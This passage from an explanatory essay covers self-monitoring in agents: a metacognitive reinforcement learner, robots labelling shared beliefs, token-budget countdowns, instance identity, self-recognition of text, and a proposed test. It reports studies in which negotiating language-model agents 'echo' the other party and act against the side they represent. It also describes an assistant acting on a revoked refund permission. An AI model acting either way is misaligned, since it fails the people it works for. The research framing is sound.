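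Suppose the rewards change from 25 and 5 to 5 and 25. The learner goes to the first corner expecting 25 and receives 5. If 25 is above its average reward, the anomaly scores 3, because the learner received less than three-quarters of what it expected. Three such anomalies score 9, so the learner starts again. If the rewards change from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, each anomaly scores only 1. Three of them score 3, so ε rises from 0.05 to 0.35 and the learner keeps what it has learned.

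| Version | Response after three anomalies | Average performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | Start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop (detects more kinds of anomaly) | Start again | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Raise ε to 0.8 for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Raise ε to 0.8, then lower it gradually | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated loop | Choose according to seriousness | 0.567 |

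The sophisticated loop's average was 7 per cent higher than the standard learner's. The benefit of noticing a change depended on how the agent responded. The simple loop helped most after large changes but did worse than no loop after the smallest ones, because it discarded knowledge that was still good. The two exploring versions scored lowest overall because exploring reduces reward. Over the last 2,000 moves, however, they reached 0.70 and 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the standard learner.

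The loop could also miss changes. A learner that avoids a corner because of a penalty will rarely find out that the penalty has become a reward. For this reason, the sophisticated loop sometimes underestimated large changes and then did worse than the sensitive loop.

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a related design that monitors the stability of its own learning. The design uses the result to control how far learning continues, and it restores trust after a period of instability.

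The grid learner had no symbol for itself and didn't need one, because the only rewards it received were its own. If two learners had pooled their records without marking which learner each record came from, a drop in one learner's rewards could have made the other discard a good policy.

### Sharing beliefs without mixing them up

Anderson and Perlis's two rescue robots face a more dangerous version of this problem. JP-B4 has to run from a train, and KQ-C5 has to keep still for a tiger. If they merge their beliefs without labels, JP-B4 may keep still and KQ-C5 may run. Each could also believe that it should both run and keep still.

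Anderson and Perlis propose that each robot store such beliefs with the owner's name, as in `believes(KQ-C5, must_keep_still)`, and label its perceptions the same way. JP-B4 can then know what KQ-C5 believes without acting on it. But the labels help only if JP-B4's action routines treat "JP-B4" as the robot's own name, so the robots need self-representing tokens as well as labels.

Keeping all beliefs separate would defeat the purpose of sharing them. Suppose JP-B4 is at (0, 0) and detects a rescue beacon at 45 degrees, while KQ-C5 is at (10, 0) and detects it at 135 degrees. The beacon is at (5, 5), where lines drawn from the two robots in those directions cross. If JP-B4 treated both readings as its own, it would draw both lines from (0, 0), and they would cross at its own position.

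JP-B4 therefore has to convert KQ-C5's reading before using it. Anderson and Perlis say that a robot needs rules for changing the form of a borrowed belief, because the new owner is in a different location and situation. They support this with the thought experiment but did not test it on a team of robots.

### Telling a language-model agent what it has left

A language-model agent calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files. The number of tokens the agent has left is a fact about itself, and if few remain, it should finish or hand over the work.

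According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some Claude models receive text about how many tokens they have left. A message at the start of a conversation gives the total number available. After each tool call, another message might state that the conversation has used 35,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, leaving 965,000. Anthropic trains these models to use the figures, and compares a model without them to a contestant on a cooking show with no clock.

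Developers can also set a smaller budget for one task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The model writes 5,000 tokens, which leaves 95,000. A tool then returns 2,800 tokens and the model writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200. The server inserts the countdown, so the model does not have to keep count.

The countdown can still be wrong when a developer's software replaces old messages with a summary to save space. The server has no record of how many tokens the deleted messages used, so the software has to supply the remaining budget. If the model started with 128,000 tokens and the deleted messages used 45,000, the remaining budget is 83,000. If the software leaves this figure out, the countdown starts again from 128,000, and the model may begin work that it cannot finish within the budget. A figure from another conversation would cause the same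 kind of mistake, and its wording would not reveal the error.

An agent without a countdown has to estimate. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict upper and lower limits for the budget they would still need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with awareness of the budget (about 0.35). They also found that training could improve this awareness. The tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows the agent, at every step, how much of each tool's budget it has used and how much remains, so the agent doesn't have to keep count.

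Anthropic's countdown is advisory, so a model can exceed it. Software can instead enforce a limit even if the model isn't told about it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap that pauses the session when the agent reaches it. The cap protects the developer's money, but an agent that isn't told about it may stop halfway through a job.

The same division of labour would suit permissions. Suppose a manager allows Robin, the travel agency's assistant, to approve refunds of up to £200, and withdraws the permission an hour later. The original message is still in Robin's conversation. If the payment software checks the current permission, it will block the refund, but Robin may already have promised it to the customer. To avoid this, Robin would have to check the current permission before promising a refund, and check that the permission is its own and not that of another assistant running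 on the same weights.

### Which instance is this?

A model has no built-in way to tell which instance it is. *Position* (2025) argues against treating language-model agents as normal agents. It considers an agent made up only of separate model calls, with no memory or tools. Someone who sends it two queries cannot tell whether they reached the same agent or two instances. Memory helps, but *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) warns that minor changes to a prompt can still disrupt an agent's apparent continuity.

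An operator can give each instance an identifier, like the stored value `my_id` in the warehouse robots. When the operator copies a conversation, the copy needs a new identifier, or both instances will take a message about "instance 7" to be about themselves.

More information about identity does not always help. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when researchers told agents with a shared goal which model family they and their peers belonged to, the agents' interactions split along those lines. The researchers also shuffled the labels while keeping the models the same, to separate the effect of the label from that of the model. They recommend telling agents only which abilities matter for the task, and leaving the model names to the software that assigns the work.

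That advice concerns labels that many instances share. An agent may still need its own identifier to recognise messages and tasks meant for it.

### Agents that take on their partner's role

An agent can also lose track of a role that its prompt states clearly. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations in which two language-model agents, one as the customer and one as the seller, negotiated over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like a hotel agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

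The researchers call this echoing. Its frequency ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and the type of sale, and customers' agents echoed more often than sellers'. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales and 17 per cent of supply negotiations. Echoing began after seven or eight turns on average. Reasoning before answering made little difference. Models that reasoned first echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 37.7 per cent for the others. Another model identified the cases, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 91 per cent of 150 sampled conversations.

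Counting completed sales would not have revealed the problem, because about 93 per cent of all conversations ended in a deal. More explicit prompts helped some models but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations even when instructed to represent only the customer.

When the researchers made GPT and Claude Sonnet agents state their role in every message, the agents echoed in about 9 per cent of conversations. This figure is not directly comparable with the overall averages because the test left out the Gemini models, including the one that echoed most. Still, the result suggests that repeating the role reduces echoing more than stating it once at the start.

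The agents in these sales had competing interests. Echoing was less common in conversations between a doctor and a patient, which involved no bargaining: 2 per cent for GPT-5, 15 to 18 per cent for the Gemini models and 30 per cent for the smallest Llama model. The study did not test teams with a shared goal, and most of its models are now more than a year old.

### Recognising one's own messages and files

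An agent that returns to a shared folder needs to know which files it wrote, because it may have to correct its own mistakes but leave a colleague's work alone. It might be able to tell by recognising its own writing.

Experiments on whether models can recognise their own text have given mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reviews a study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models had some ability to do this and could become very good at it with training. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability, because the models chose the answer they thought was best. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also found that apparent recognition could rest on judgements of quality, so it includes further tests on texts where quality was a weaker clue.

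Accuracy can also be a misleading score for self-recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used collections of 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models. A model that always denied having written the text would be right 90 per cent of the time without recognising anything. The paper therefore also reported a score that reflects how many of its own texts a model finds.

Models may process their own text differently even when they cannot identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read. Each of five post-trained models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a direction in a Llama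 model's activations that they could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

Even perfect recognition of this kind would identify only the model, not the instance. Two instances of Robin writing to the same folder would write in the same style. The software should therefore record which instance wrote each file, at the time of writing and in a place that other agents cannot edit.

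### Five requirements

These cases and the earlier robot designs suggest five requirements for an agent that must monitor itself among other agents or copies of itself.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A reserved self-representing token | The agent stores a fact about itself under a name that its action routines treat as another agent's | Argument, from JP-B4's search for itself |
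| A self-specific source for each monitored fact | The agent takes another agent's state, or a false statement, to be a fact about itself | Argument, plus the mirror test, where a false statement about colour misled some models |
| A link from the token to action | The agent describes its state correctly but does nothing about it | Argument, plus models that named their own colour and went to the wrong cube |
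| A time on each stored fact | The agent acts on an old budget, permission or alarm | Argument, plus problems that arose in building the robot Cassie |
| Rebinding after copying, renaming or an update | Two copies answer to one name, or an agent ignores reports under its new name | Argument |

The experiments in the table mainly show that the failures happen, not that meeting the requirement would prevent them. Evidence that a remedy works comes from the reinforcement learner, which did better with the loop, and from the negotiating agents that had to repeat their role. Neither experiment tested the whole list.

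A small system can meet some of the requirements without extra parts. The grid learner did not need a token because it worked alone. A thermostat that acts on each reading immediately does not need to store the time.

Rebinding means making sure that names and stored facts are attached to the right agent after a change. An update can make an agent's expectations of itself outdated. If a technician fits a faster motor, a robot with the metacognitive loop may treat every trip as an anomaly until it learns how long trips now take. A language-model agent may find a note saying "I cannot read images" that was written before new weights gave it that ability.

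### A test with three versions of one fact

A designer can test for several of these failures by supplying the same fact in three ways and comparing what the agent does. Suppose the agent is instance 7, and its instructions say to write a handover note when fewer than 5,000 tokens remain. In separate runs, it learns that 4,000 remain from one of these sources:

- Third person: a message says "Instance 7 has 4,000 tokens left."
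- First person: a message says "You have 4,000 tokens left."
- Sensor: the server's own countdown shows 4,000.

An agent might write a note whatever its budget, so each version also needs runs in which the figure is 400,000. For each version, the designer calculates

Δ = *P*(note | 4,000 left) − *P*(note | 400,000 left),

where *P* is the share of runs in which the agent writes the note. If it does so in 90 per cent of the runs with 4,000 tokens and 10 per cent of those with 400,000, Δ is 0.8.

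| Third person | First person | Sensor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The agent connects its name with itself and acts on the fact |
| Near zero | High | High | It does not connect "instance 7" with itself |
| Near zero | Near zero | High | The countdown affects its actions directly, but statements do not |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | It does not connect the fact with action, or it ranks another goal higher |

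The first row needs a further check, because an agent that reacted to any report of a low budget would produce the same results. The designer should also send reports about instance 3, which should not make instance 7 write a note. For the second row, if the cause is a missing bridging belief, adding "You are instance 7" to the prompt should raise the third-person score. For the last row, asking the agent how many tokens it has left would show whether it registered the fact.

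*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) used a similar comparison to study when models choose to use tools. In one version, the prompt stated how many more tool calls the model could afford. In another, it gave the total budget, the price of a call and the number of calls so far, and the model had to work out how many were left. With a budget of $10,000, a price of $50 per call and 30 calls made, it could afford another 170. Both versions addressed the model as "you", so the comparison tested whether the model could do the calculation, not whether it knew whom the fact was about.

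For a language model, the countdown also arrives as text, so the sensor version differs from the first-person version only if users cannot write or imitate the countdown. The designer can test this with a user message that contradicts the countdown. If a user tells the agent that 400,000 tokens remain and the countdown shows 4,000, the agent should write the note.

The designer should then repeat the test after renaming the agent and after copying it. Suppose two copies are running, one with 4,000 tokens left and the other with 400,000. Only the first should write a note in response to its countdown. A message about "instance 7" might make both copies write one until the operator gives each its own name.
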